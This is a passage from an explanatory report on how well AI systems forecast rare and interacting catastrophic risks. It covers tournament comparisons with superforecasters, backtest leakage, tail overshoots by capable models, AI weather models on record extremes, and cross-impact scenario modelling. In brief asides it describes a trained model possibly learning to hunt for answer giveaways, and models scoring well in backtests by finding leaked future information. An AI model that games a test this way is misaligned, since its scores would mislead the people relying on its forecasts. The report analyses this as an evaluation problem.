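| Complete system | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

The correction contributed more than the supervisor did. The complete system scored no better than the corrected average, so it's unclear how much the supervisor adds once the correction is applied. The same correction improves human forecasts, so Alur and colleagues applied it to the superforecasters' median, at the strength that gave the median its best score. Their system still scored slightly better than the corrected median.

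Other successful systems use similar designs. According to *FutureEval*, an overview of the bot tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus, most winners combine several forecasts, correct the result, and set a minimum and maximum probability. Good scaffolding, meaning everything built around the language model, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

### Training on questions with known answers

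Scaffolding leaves the language model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to forecast by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They can train it on questions about events that happened after its knowledge ends, since the outcomes are already known to them but not to the model. Waiting for new events to happen would make training very slow.

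In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used one language model to turn about 248,000 news articles into roughly 745,000 candidate training questions, and another to filter and edit them, which left about 52,000. The questions ask for a name or a place, for example who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The researchers avoided yes-or-no questions because a model that reasons badly still gets about half of them right, and training would then reward the bad reasoning.

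The model attempts each question several times, each time giving an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*². At 60% confidence, a right answer scores 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36, while at 90% the scores are 0.99 and −0.81. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its best estimate of *p*. Training then favours the attempts that scored above the average for that question.

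This score alone made the model explore too little on hard questions. A right answer given at 10% confidence earns only 0.19, so the model gained little by trying unlikely answers. Rewarding only right answers damaged calibration, so the researchers combined the two rewards. They also cleaned the questions, because more than 40% of those selected gave away the answer. Training on the uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for giveaways. After training on the cleaned questions, a small model matched much larger commercial ones on events from May to August 2025.

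### Comparisons with human forecasters

In mid-2025 the evidence still favoured skilled human forecasters over AI. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the leading models' Brier scores on 464 Metaculus questions were better than those of the crowd of ordinary users but significantly worse than those of a group of experts.

Since then, much of the argument has been about ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and its "dataset" questions come from templates filled in with published data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, so the answer can't be in a model's training data. Results are on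 the Brier Index, adjusted for question difficulty. Without the adjustment, the index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50.

In spring 2026, superforecasters still led AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts. These scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059.

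The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and a system from the company Cassi had now become the first to rank above their median on market questions. The market result was more impressive because those questions more often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions suit language models' ability to look up data and calculate base rates. The Institute said the evidence was more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

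The comparison also relied on forecasts from 2024, when the Institute had last surveyed superforecasters. It estimated how they would compare on newer questions by a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams forecast better than individuals. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about teams is reasonable. An AI system that matches the median of separate forecasts may not match people who discuss the question and revise their answers as news comes in.

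FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, avoids the problem of old forecasts because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered 173 bots on 297 questions and had ten professional forecasters answer 99 of them. It hid the professionals' forecasts so bots could not copy them. It chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions for the bot team, to avoid picking bots that were merely lucky on the shared ones. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. Negative scores in the table mean the professionals did better.

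| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (inferred from the p-value) |

The bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck. It is harder to tell whether they have caught up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. The test may have failed to find a difference because there is none or because it had too few questions to reveal one, so the p-value should not be read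 as a 94% chance that the teams are equally good.

The 99 spring questions were too few to detect a gap of 1.25 points. The difference between the teams varied so much from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, that a gap of that size would only just become significant with about 800 questions. The summer p-value implies an even wider margin of error, so the professionals could be six points better or worse. To show that the teams are equal, Metaculus would have to decide in advance how large a gap is too small to matter, then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The spring result would just pass with a limit of five points, but the summer result would fail, and both would fail with a limit of two.

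Humans do better in the individual rankings. In summer 2026, professionals took six of the top ten places, including the top four, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Metaculus warns that luck affects these rankings more than it affects the team comparison, but the best individual professionals probably still have an edge over the best individual bots.

Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to everyone. Robert de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 Cup and that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in August. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He now attributes much of their success to speed. For a question about an Ethiopian election, Preseen's system read results in Amharic from the election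 board's documents. But de Neufville regards tournament placings as closer to exhibition results than to a strict comparison. A bot with simpler scaffolding, entered by Metaculus itself, came 33rd of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions in the spring Cup.

### How tests can mislead

Many published scores come from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened while its developers try to hide the outcome from it, which is surprisingly hard. Alur and colleagues asked a search service for information available in July 2024 about a company's shares, and it returned a price from July 2025 because the web page displayed a live price. Wikipedia articles can also reveal later information, since a search usually returns the current version.

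The researchers estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked information from after the forecast date. When they assumed that the system had no skill on any question with several suspected leaks, its Brier score worsened only slightly, from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Another model they tried seemed to be the best until they found that 17% of its searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions. A model may therefore do well in a backtest only because it is good at finding leaks.

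A newer backtest, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), gave eight recent models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. To keep later information out of the search results, it combined screened web pages with an archive of pages saved before the forecast date. Searching the archive alone, which can't contain later news, produced about four-fifths of the improvement that the models got from both sources together, so most of the benefit of search in this test didn't come from leaked later information.

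The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a squared error only about 31% lower than always answering 50% would give. On roughly a quarter of the questions, the models on average did worse than an answer of 50% would have, both with and without search. Some trusted a rumour on social media over a more recent official statement. Others followed a public consensus that proved wrong, or applied a correct fact to the wrong case. These were single runs, without the averaging and correction that specialised systems add. Those steps would help with erratic answers but not with errors that all the runs share.

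An AI forecaster may also score well without adding any information if it is shown prediction market prices, which already summarise what many traders know. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues found that the price alone had a Brier score of 0.096. The best AI entry in the original ForecastBench results had been shown such prices and scored about 0.107, so it would have done better by repeating them. Alur and colleagues' own system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, so it added information beyond the price. *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

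The same article describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanation, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, markets in the low 90s and the AI at first below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but Good Judgment selected this example, and anyone who keeps giving uncertain events a 100% chance will eventually be wrong and score very badly. Unusual chains of disasters seldom have an active market to consult, so scores that depend on market prices are weak evidence of how well a system would forecast them.

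Whether an AI forecaster beats the market can depend on the choice of questions. Alur and colleagues' system was more accurate than the market price on those 76 questions, but less accurate on a harder set of 1,610 about politics, economics and technology, where it scored 0.1258 against the market's 0.1106 (lower is better). A combination of the two that gave the AI about a third of the weight scored 0.106, slightly better than the market alone. An AI forecaster can therefore improve the best available human judgement even when it is less accurate on its own.

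A score is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket without letting them search. On questions about events after the models' training, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, but that baseline is easy to beat because far fewer than half of the questions resolved "yes". Giving every question the overall frequency of "yes", without reading any of them, would have scored about 0.216.

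Finally, almost all these tests cover short periods. ForecastBench ranks a new system on its main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts, and on a preliminary one after about ten days. FutureEval questions resolve within a few months. The present situation and recent trends are a good guide to outcomes over such periods, but less so over decades. Nobody has yet been able to test AI forecasters over periods that long.

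### The questions the tests cover

FutureEval questions cover a wide range of topics, including pandemics, geopolitics and nuclear risks. Typical ones ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Wang and colleagues' questions fall into nine areas, including finance, sport, health and weather. The models did best on health. Search helped little on geopolitics or even made forecasts worse, perhaps because the models found mostly commentary and competing predictions. That is a bad sign for forecasts of war, although results for single areas rest on as few as 13 questions.

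Few of the questions in any of these tests are about global catastrophes, and those that are nearly always resolve "no". AI progress also matters for catastrophic risk and produces many more surprises, but AI forecasters seem to underestimate it, as humans do. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have both done so every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

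Forecasting interacting risks requires estimating the probabilities of combined and conditional events, which comparisons of AI with human forecasters mostly leave out. ForecastBench has included questions about whether two events will both happen, but only language models answered them. Alur and colleagues built their system for simple yes-or-no questions and say that conditional ones would need significant further work. Alexander, who talked to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff expected gradual improvement, and in November 2026 they still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

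## Are AI forecasts reliable for rare and extreme events?

A good average score on ordinary yes-or-no questions is weak evidence that a forecaster handles extremes well. Catastrophe analysts care more about the tail, the extreme, improbable end of the range of outcomes, such as how many people a new virus might infect if things go unusually badly. Language models have made enormous errors on questions like this, and in several tests the more capable models did worse. For the smallest probabilities, it is almost impossible to find out which forecaster is right.

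### Scoring a whole range of outcomes

A question such as "Will there be more than 25,000 cases next month?" leaves out how far beyond 25,000 the number might go. A forecaster can cover that by spreading probability over all the possible numbers. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well such a forecast matched the outcome. For every threshold *z*, the forecast implies a probability *F*(*z*) that the outcome will be *z* or lower. The score squares the error at each threshold, just as the Brier score does for a single question, and adds up the results over all thresholds:

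CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1(*y* ≤ *z*)]² d*z*

Here *y* is the actual outcome, and 1(*y* ≤ *z*) equals 1 if the outcome was *z* or lower and 0 if it was higher. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, predict next month's cases as follows:

| | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Ben | 25% | 55% | 0% | 20% |

There turn out to be 20,000 cases. Between 10,000 and 20,000, both forecasters are off by 25 percentage points, which adds 0.25² × 10,000 = 625 to each forecaster's penalty. Above 20,000, Ann is off by 25 points over a range of 10,000 cases, which adds another 625 and brings her total to 1,250. Ben is off by only 20 points, but over a range of 280,000 cases, which adds 0.2² × 280,000 = 11,200 and brings his total to 11,825.

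But Ben does better on the yes-or-no question about 25,000 cases, with a Brier score of 0.04 to Ann's 0.0625. His high figure could also be reasonable. If outbreaks reached 300,000 cases more than about one time in ten, and 20,000 otherwise, Ben would have the better CRPS on average.

### Growth that suddenly stops

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found the same reversal in language models. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests. Each model gave five percentiles for a future quantity. The quantity should be below the 90th percentile, for example, nine times out of ten. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is +1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

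Their first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight wars. The researchers let AI players start a game, stopped it partway through and turned the situation into a written report. The language models then forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population at seven later points. Because each game was new, no model could have seen the outcome in training. At the shortest horizon, more capable models were clearly better, with a correlation of +0.67 between capability and accuracy. At the longest, they tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

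More capable models did worse on the four quantities that often fall in the game (treasury, territory, population and number of cities). They did better on the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and on the overall score, which rarely falls for long. But only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own.

A game is too complex to show what causes this, so the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard infection model. In each one, daily cases grow exponentially until a public health measure cuts transmission, and then they decline. The researchers gave the language models 60 days of the rising numbers, without saying what they represented, and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, they also used series that rise in a straight line and then drop.

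| Test | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza, recent American seasons | +0.14 (could be chance) |

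More capable models kept their advantage on straight-line growth even when the drop was permanent, so the drop alone does not explain the result. The problem arises when growth is faster than linear and then stops, because more capable models are better at recognising exponential growth and extend it further. A number that doubles every ten days would be two million times as high after 210 days. Over the same period, a number that had risen by one a day from zero to 60 would reach only 270, so even a forecaster who missed the drop completely could not be wrong by much.

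The measles data are the best evidence that this happens outside artificial or hand-picked cases. The researchers chose the house prices, hyperinflations and Covid-19 outbreaks because they knew that the growth had ended. For measles, they used every season from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, in every American state with enough data, which gave 1,339 state-seasons. They gave the models 12 weeks of cases, from the late-summer low into the rise, and the longer forecasts extended past the usual peak.

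### An error in the upper tail

Nearly all of the reversal comes from the high percentiles. For the four game quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10th percentile stayed about the same. More capable models were no worse at forecasting a collapse, but they also set their 90th percentiles much higher.

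The more capable models were often right to set higher 90th percentiles. Outcomes should fall below an accurate 90th percentile 90% of the time. For measles 16 weeks ahead, they did so only 21% of the time on average across models, so most of the forecasts were much too low. The more capable models came closer to 90%, but they scored worse on CRPS because some of their forecasts were far too high. Several models had an average error of more than 100,000 cases, while some of the best averaged about 400. A worse CRPS here means a greater average distance from the outcome, and a few extreme forecasts can account for most of that average.

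Yes-or-no scoring does not reveal such overshoots. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. They also converted the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts, such as the probability that the treasury would exceed a typical value. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation was +0.50, compared with −0.51 for the CRPS of the same forecasts. ForecastBench and most other tests of AI forecasters ask only yes-or-no questions, so they would not detect this failure.

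Merrill and colleagues recommend either using a score such as CRPS or asking yes-or-no questions with thresholds high in the tail. Those thresholds may have to be very high. For measles, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold tested, up to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. The errors that worsen their forecasts must therefore be mostly above that level. Questions about global catastrophes, such as whether a new disease will kill a tenth of humanity, have thresholds in this range. A model that extends early exponential growth too far would overestimate the probability of such an event.

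### Limits of the finding

The effect did not appear for influenza, although the researchers expected it in any data with explosive growth followed by a fall. They suggest flu seasons don't overshoot enough to produce it, since even the most explosive historical ones had a median overshoot of only about threefold. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, and the historical flu test covered only seven models.

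In most tests outside the game, Merrill and colleagues also used an unusual setup, with reasoning (the intermediate text a model writes before answering) set to the lowest level available. But more reasoning may not help much. When they reran three of the strongest models on some of the measles data with extended reasoning, the long-range results hardly changed. In the game, where models used their default settings, the correlation among the 11 that reasoned was −0.56, though with so few models this could be chance.

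The models could not search for news, and the researchers did not combine several runs, which would probably have removed some of the most extreme estimates. Developers have since released stronger models, and the pattern may not hold for them.

In the real-world tests, the models were at first given only numbers. Adding the country and starting date raised the Covid-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, presumably because the models' training data covered the pandemic. For measles, adding one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease raised the correlation 20 weeks ahead from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the subject also helped with house prices but made no difference for hyperinflation.

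When asked what had been happening in each country at the time, four of the models identified the hyperinflation in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. Analysts therefore can't assume that a model's forecasts reflect the risks it lists in its reasoning.

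A separate experiment suggests that the problem grows with both a model's size and the training that turns it into an assistant. Researchers had two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after this training, predict how artificial epidemics would continue. The training made the error at least ten times as large in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one, but it never did so for straight-line growth.

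### Storms unlike any in the training data

Weather forecasting allows much stricter tests of how AI handles unprecedented events, because researchers can remove certain storms from a model's training data and see whether it can still forecast similar ones. Unlike language models, AI weather models learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next from reconstructions of several decades of past weather. Conventional weather models instead solve physics equations.

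In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of FourCastNet, a model from 2022. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. One version was trained on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and the other on the same data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. The researchers then tested both on 20 Category 5 storms from later years. The version trained without strong tropical cyclones could not forecast them. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

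The model's ordinary scores did not reveal this. It was about as accurate as the fully trained version on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Its training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low air pressure, but these work differently and did not help. Strong cyclones from other oceans did help, since a version trained on many of them, but on none from the western Pacific, could forecast some of the strong cyclones there.

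A year later, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar weakness in three newer AI models, which underestimated how often local records for heat, cold and wind would be broken and by how much. Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" at past extremes (University of Geneva, *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*).

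Other researchers soon objected that the comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, such a model should forecast 39. When the temperature reaches 42, that forecast is three degrees too low, even though it was the best one by the standard the model was trained on. This shortfall grows as researchers select more extreme days. A conventional model produces one possible course of the weather, which can include extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to both kinds of forecast and found that the AI models were usually more informative about extremes, including records.

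Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible forecasts, so researchers can compare probabilities directly. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of these systems with the leading physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39 and 45% of record temperatures exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller when forecasts were compared with weather station measurements, at 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble and 50 to 52% for the AI systems. The study covered only temperature and only one year.

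Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, used a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that counts only errors beyond the old record. Two days ahead, four AI systems had errors 18 to 34% smaller than the physics-based ensemble for heat and 34 to 41% smaller for cold. Results for wind were mixed. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from raising fewer false alarms when no record fell. When a record did fall, its errors on this measure barely changed. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but people preparing for disasters would also want to know how well a system forecasts the extremes that do occur.

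Scoring forecasts only on the disasters that happen would make predicting disaster all the time the best strategy, so Van Velthoven and colleagues report both kinds of result. The rarity of extreme events limits what they can conclude. They found only 28 cases where heat exceeded the old record by two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, and some of those cases probably belonged to the same heatwaves.

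It can even be unclear whether a heat record was broken. Wessel and colleagues compared two widely used reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained about 623,000 local heat records and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The researchers' choice of which reconstruction to treat as the truth sometimes changed which forecasting system performed better.

For tropical cyclones, the newer AI systems are excellent at predicting a storm's path but less good at predicting its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. Models also differ a great deal. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Hurricane Center found WeatherNext the best individual model for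 both path and strength in the 2025 season. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the European weather centre's AI model was also very good at predicting paths that season but showed no skill at predicting strength.

These findings don't overturn the gray swan result, because a local heat record may be an ordinary temperature somewhere else, and the newer systems trained on data that include Category 5 storms. Wessel and colleagues say it remains open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the gray swan experiment with the newer systems, removing strong storms from their training data.

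If the lesson carries over to other risks, which is uncertain, AI should do better where the historical record contains events that work in a similar way. A model may learn something about large epidemics from small ones, but a nuclear war between great powers has no such precedent. Weather researchers can use physics to fill gaps in the record. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating extreme storms with conventional models and adding the results to the training data. However, nobody has equations of comparable quality for how governments behave in a war.

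AI models can still be useful for imagining extremes. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used an AI weather model to simulate Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to the starting conditions until the simulated storm struck the American East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with lower pressure. Emergency planners can use such a scenario to test their preparations, but it does not show how likely such a storm is.

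### Why small probabilities are almost untestable

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against thousands of outcomes every day, but global catastrophes provide almost none, which makes serious errors hard to detect. Suppose an event that would kill 800 million people has a true probability of 1%. Ann correctly says 1%, and Ben says 0.1%. Ann therefore expects 8 million deaths, while Ben expects 800,000.

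If the event does not happen, Ann's Brier score is 0.0001 and Ben's is 0.000001, which puts Ben ahead by 0.000099. If it does happen, Ann scores 0.9801 and Ben 0.9980, which puts Ann ahead by 0.0179. Ann's average lead per question is therefore

0.01 × 0.0179 − 0.99 × 0.000099 ≈ 0.000081.

By comparison, the gap between superforecasters and AI on ForecastBench's market questions in spring 2026 was about 0.02, roughly 250 times as large. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten about every small risk with almost no effect on their average score.

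Chance variation can easily exceed a lead this small. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is about 0.00179 per question, so the standard error of the average difference over *n* independent questions is 0.00179/√*n*. Ann's expected lead of 0.000081 per question equals two standard errors, a common standard for ruling out chance, when *n* is (2 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)², or about 2,000.

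It takes fewer questions to distinguish Ann from Ben with the logarithmic score. This score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes Ben much more heavily for treating a real event as nearly impossible. Ann's average lead is then 0.0141 with a standard deviation of 0.230, so her expected lead equals two standard errors after about 1,100 questions. Even with that many, her actual lead would reach two standard errors only about half the time.

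If the only aim is to show that Ben's 0.1% is too low, counting events is quicker. If Ben gave 0.1% to each of 300 independent questions and was right, the chance of two or more events would be less than 4%. If the true probability was 1%, that chance would be about 80%. But 300 independent questions about possible global catastrophes are far more than anyone will be able to score. The next hundred years will give only one answer to whether a nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity within a century. Splitting the century into yearly questions doesn't help, because each year's probability is only about a hundredth as large.

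The questions also have to be independent. If forecasters ask whether a pandemic will strike each of 200 countries, they get 200 answers, but a single virus can determine all of them.

Some systems, such as Alur and colleagues', adjust low forecasts to make them lower still. This can improve the average score on ordinary questions while making estimates of catastrophes far too low, and the score would not reveal the error. Many bots use a minimum probability, which has the opposite effect. A 1% minimum worsens the score by at most 0.0001 when an event does not happen, but the bot would give an asteroid strike and a major war the same 1% if its unadjusted forecasts for both were lower. An analyst who wants a figure for a small risk should ask for the forecast before any such adjustment.

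### Checks that need no outcome

Consistency checks can reveal some forecasting mistakes before the outcome is known. For example, the probability that a pandemic kills at least 10% of humanity can't be higher than the probability that it kills at least 1%, because any pandemic that kills at least 10% also kills at least 1%. Reciprocal scoring doesn't require an outcome either, but it compares a forecaster's answers with other people's rather than with each other.

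Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested whether GPT-5.1 follows three such rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The probabilities of a set of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, must also add up to 100%. A broader event must be at least as likely as a narrower one that it includes. They gave the model a search tool and asked it each question separately, as users normally do. It broke all three rules. For an event and its opposite, the sum of its two answers typically missed 100% by about 22 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.047).

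The correction that pushes forecasts away from 50% can make these inconsistencies worse. If a forecaster gives three candidates chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, Alur and colleagues' version would change these to about 50%, 13% and 13%, which add up to only 76%. When Yuan and colleagues tried a similar correction, violations of the rules for how probabilities should add up rose by 28%.

To correct the forecasts, they had one model write related questions and GPT-5.1 answer them all. They then trained a smaller model to revise the probabilities using the answers and the reasoning behind them. On questions from ForecastBench, violations fell by 82 to 90%, and the Brier score improved by 9.3%. When they gave the smaller model only the probabilities, the score improved by 2.7%. Contradictory answers are therefore useful mainly as a sign that the system missed something in one of them, and rereading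 the evidence can show what it missed.

But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues also asked a language model with no special training to reconcile the answers. It removed every violation, but the resulting forecasts had a Brier score 4% worse than the originals. A forecaster who gives a nuclear war this century a 1% chance and its absence 99% is consistent, and so is one who says 40% and 60%, because the rules only constrain how probabilities relate to each other. A model that relies on the same mistaken assumption in all its answers may therefore still produce consistent forecasts.

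The most useful rule for interacting risks connects conditional and overall probabilities, and it is not one of the three that Yuan and colleagues tested. The overall chance of B must equal the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens, plus the chance of no A times the chance of B if A does not happen. In the earlier example of two disasters, B has a 5% chance without A and a 30% chance with it, so a forecaster who thinks A could happen but puts the overall chance of B at 5% has made a mistake.

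This check is weak when A is very rare. If A has a 0.1% chance, changing the chance of B after A from 5% to 90% raises the overall chance of B only from 5% to 5.085%. Forecasters seldom give such precise figures, so a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 18 about the chance of a pandemic after a nuclear war and still pass the check.

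## Can AI help to model how the risks interact?

Language models can already do much of the work of building a model of interacting risks. They can collect causal claims from documents, diagram them, and fill in tables of more than a thousand judgements within days. It is far less clear whether these judgements are good, because researchers have rarely compared them with those of human experts. The most detailed comparison concerns clothing shipments from Shanghai to Scandinavia rather than catastrophic risks.

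A model of how the risks interact needs many judgements because each conditional probability describes only one link. Someone who has judged every link in a feedback loop still doesn't know whether the loop's overall effect grows or dies away.

### The Polycrisis Core Model

The most ambitious attempt to combine such links is the Polycrisis Core Model, built by the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. Several of its builders also worked on the stress-trigger-crisis model. *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0* (Homer-Dixon, 2026) divides the world into 11 systems: polities, violence, world order, the economy, inequality, energy, ecosystems, health, food, transport and information technology. Each system has three to five possible states, making 45 in total. Health, for example, can have a high, medium or low burden of disease, and violence ranges from low levels to a great power war. A scenario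 combines one state from each system, which gives 4,050,000 possible scenarios.

Nobody could judge four million scenarios one by one, so the team judged pairs of states. It scored how strongly each state of one system would promote or inhibit each state of another in 2040, on a scale from −3 to +3. For example, the team was highly confident that widespread "nonocracy" (its word for very weak or absent central government) would promote a fragmented world order, so it gave that pair a score of +3. The scores for one state's effects on all the states of another system must add up to zero, so scoring one outcome as more likely requires scoring others as less likely.

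The table contains 1,832 scores, one for every possible pair. The team can choose only 1,382 of them freely, because the zero-sum rule determines the rest. Many may be zeros. A zero can mean that one state has no effect on another, that its effects cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge, and the calculation treats all three the same way.

The nine team members made all these judgements themselves, drawing on data and published studies, and used ordinary software for the calculations. Homer-Dixon chose this approach over the kind of simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of resource use and collapse. Such simulations need measured quantities, so they favour physical processes over social ones. Experts on politics seldom have equations, but they can often say that one development would probably encourage another.

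### A small example

The German scholar Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the method, called cross-impact balance analysis, in the early 2000s. Homer-Dixon explains it with three imaginary systems. Systems 1 and 2 have two states each, and system 3 has three. In the matrix of these states, the rows are causes and the columns are effects.

| | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
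| **1A** | | | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| **1B** | | | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **2A** | 1 | −1 | | | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **2B** | 0 | 0 | | | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **3A** | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **3B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **3C** | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | | | |

In the scenario (B, A, C), system 1 is in state B, system 2 in state A and system 3 in state C. Adding up the rows for 1B, 2A and 3C tests whether the scenario is consistent. State 1A gets 1 from 2A and 2 from 3C, a total of 3, while 1B gets −3. System 1 is inconsistent because the other systems push it towards A, but the scenario has it in B. System 3 is also inconsistent, because 3A gets 2 and 3C gets 0.

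A scenario is consistent if every system is already in the state with the highest total. These are the totals for four of the twelve possible scenarios:

| Scenario | System 1 (A, B) | System 2 (A, B) | System 3 (A, B, C) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B, A, C) | 3, −3 | 1, −1 | 2, −2, 0 | No |
| (A, A, C) | 3, −3 | 3, −3 | 1, −3, 2 | Yes |
| (A, A, A) | −2, 2 | 3, −3 | 1, −3, 2 | No |
| (B, A, A) | −2, 2 | 1, −1 | 2, −2, 0 | Yes |

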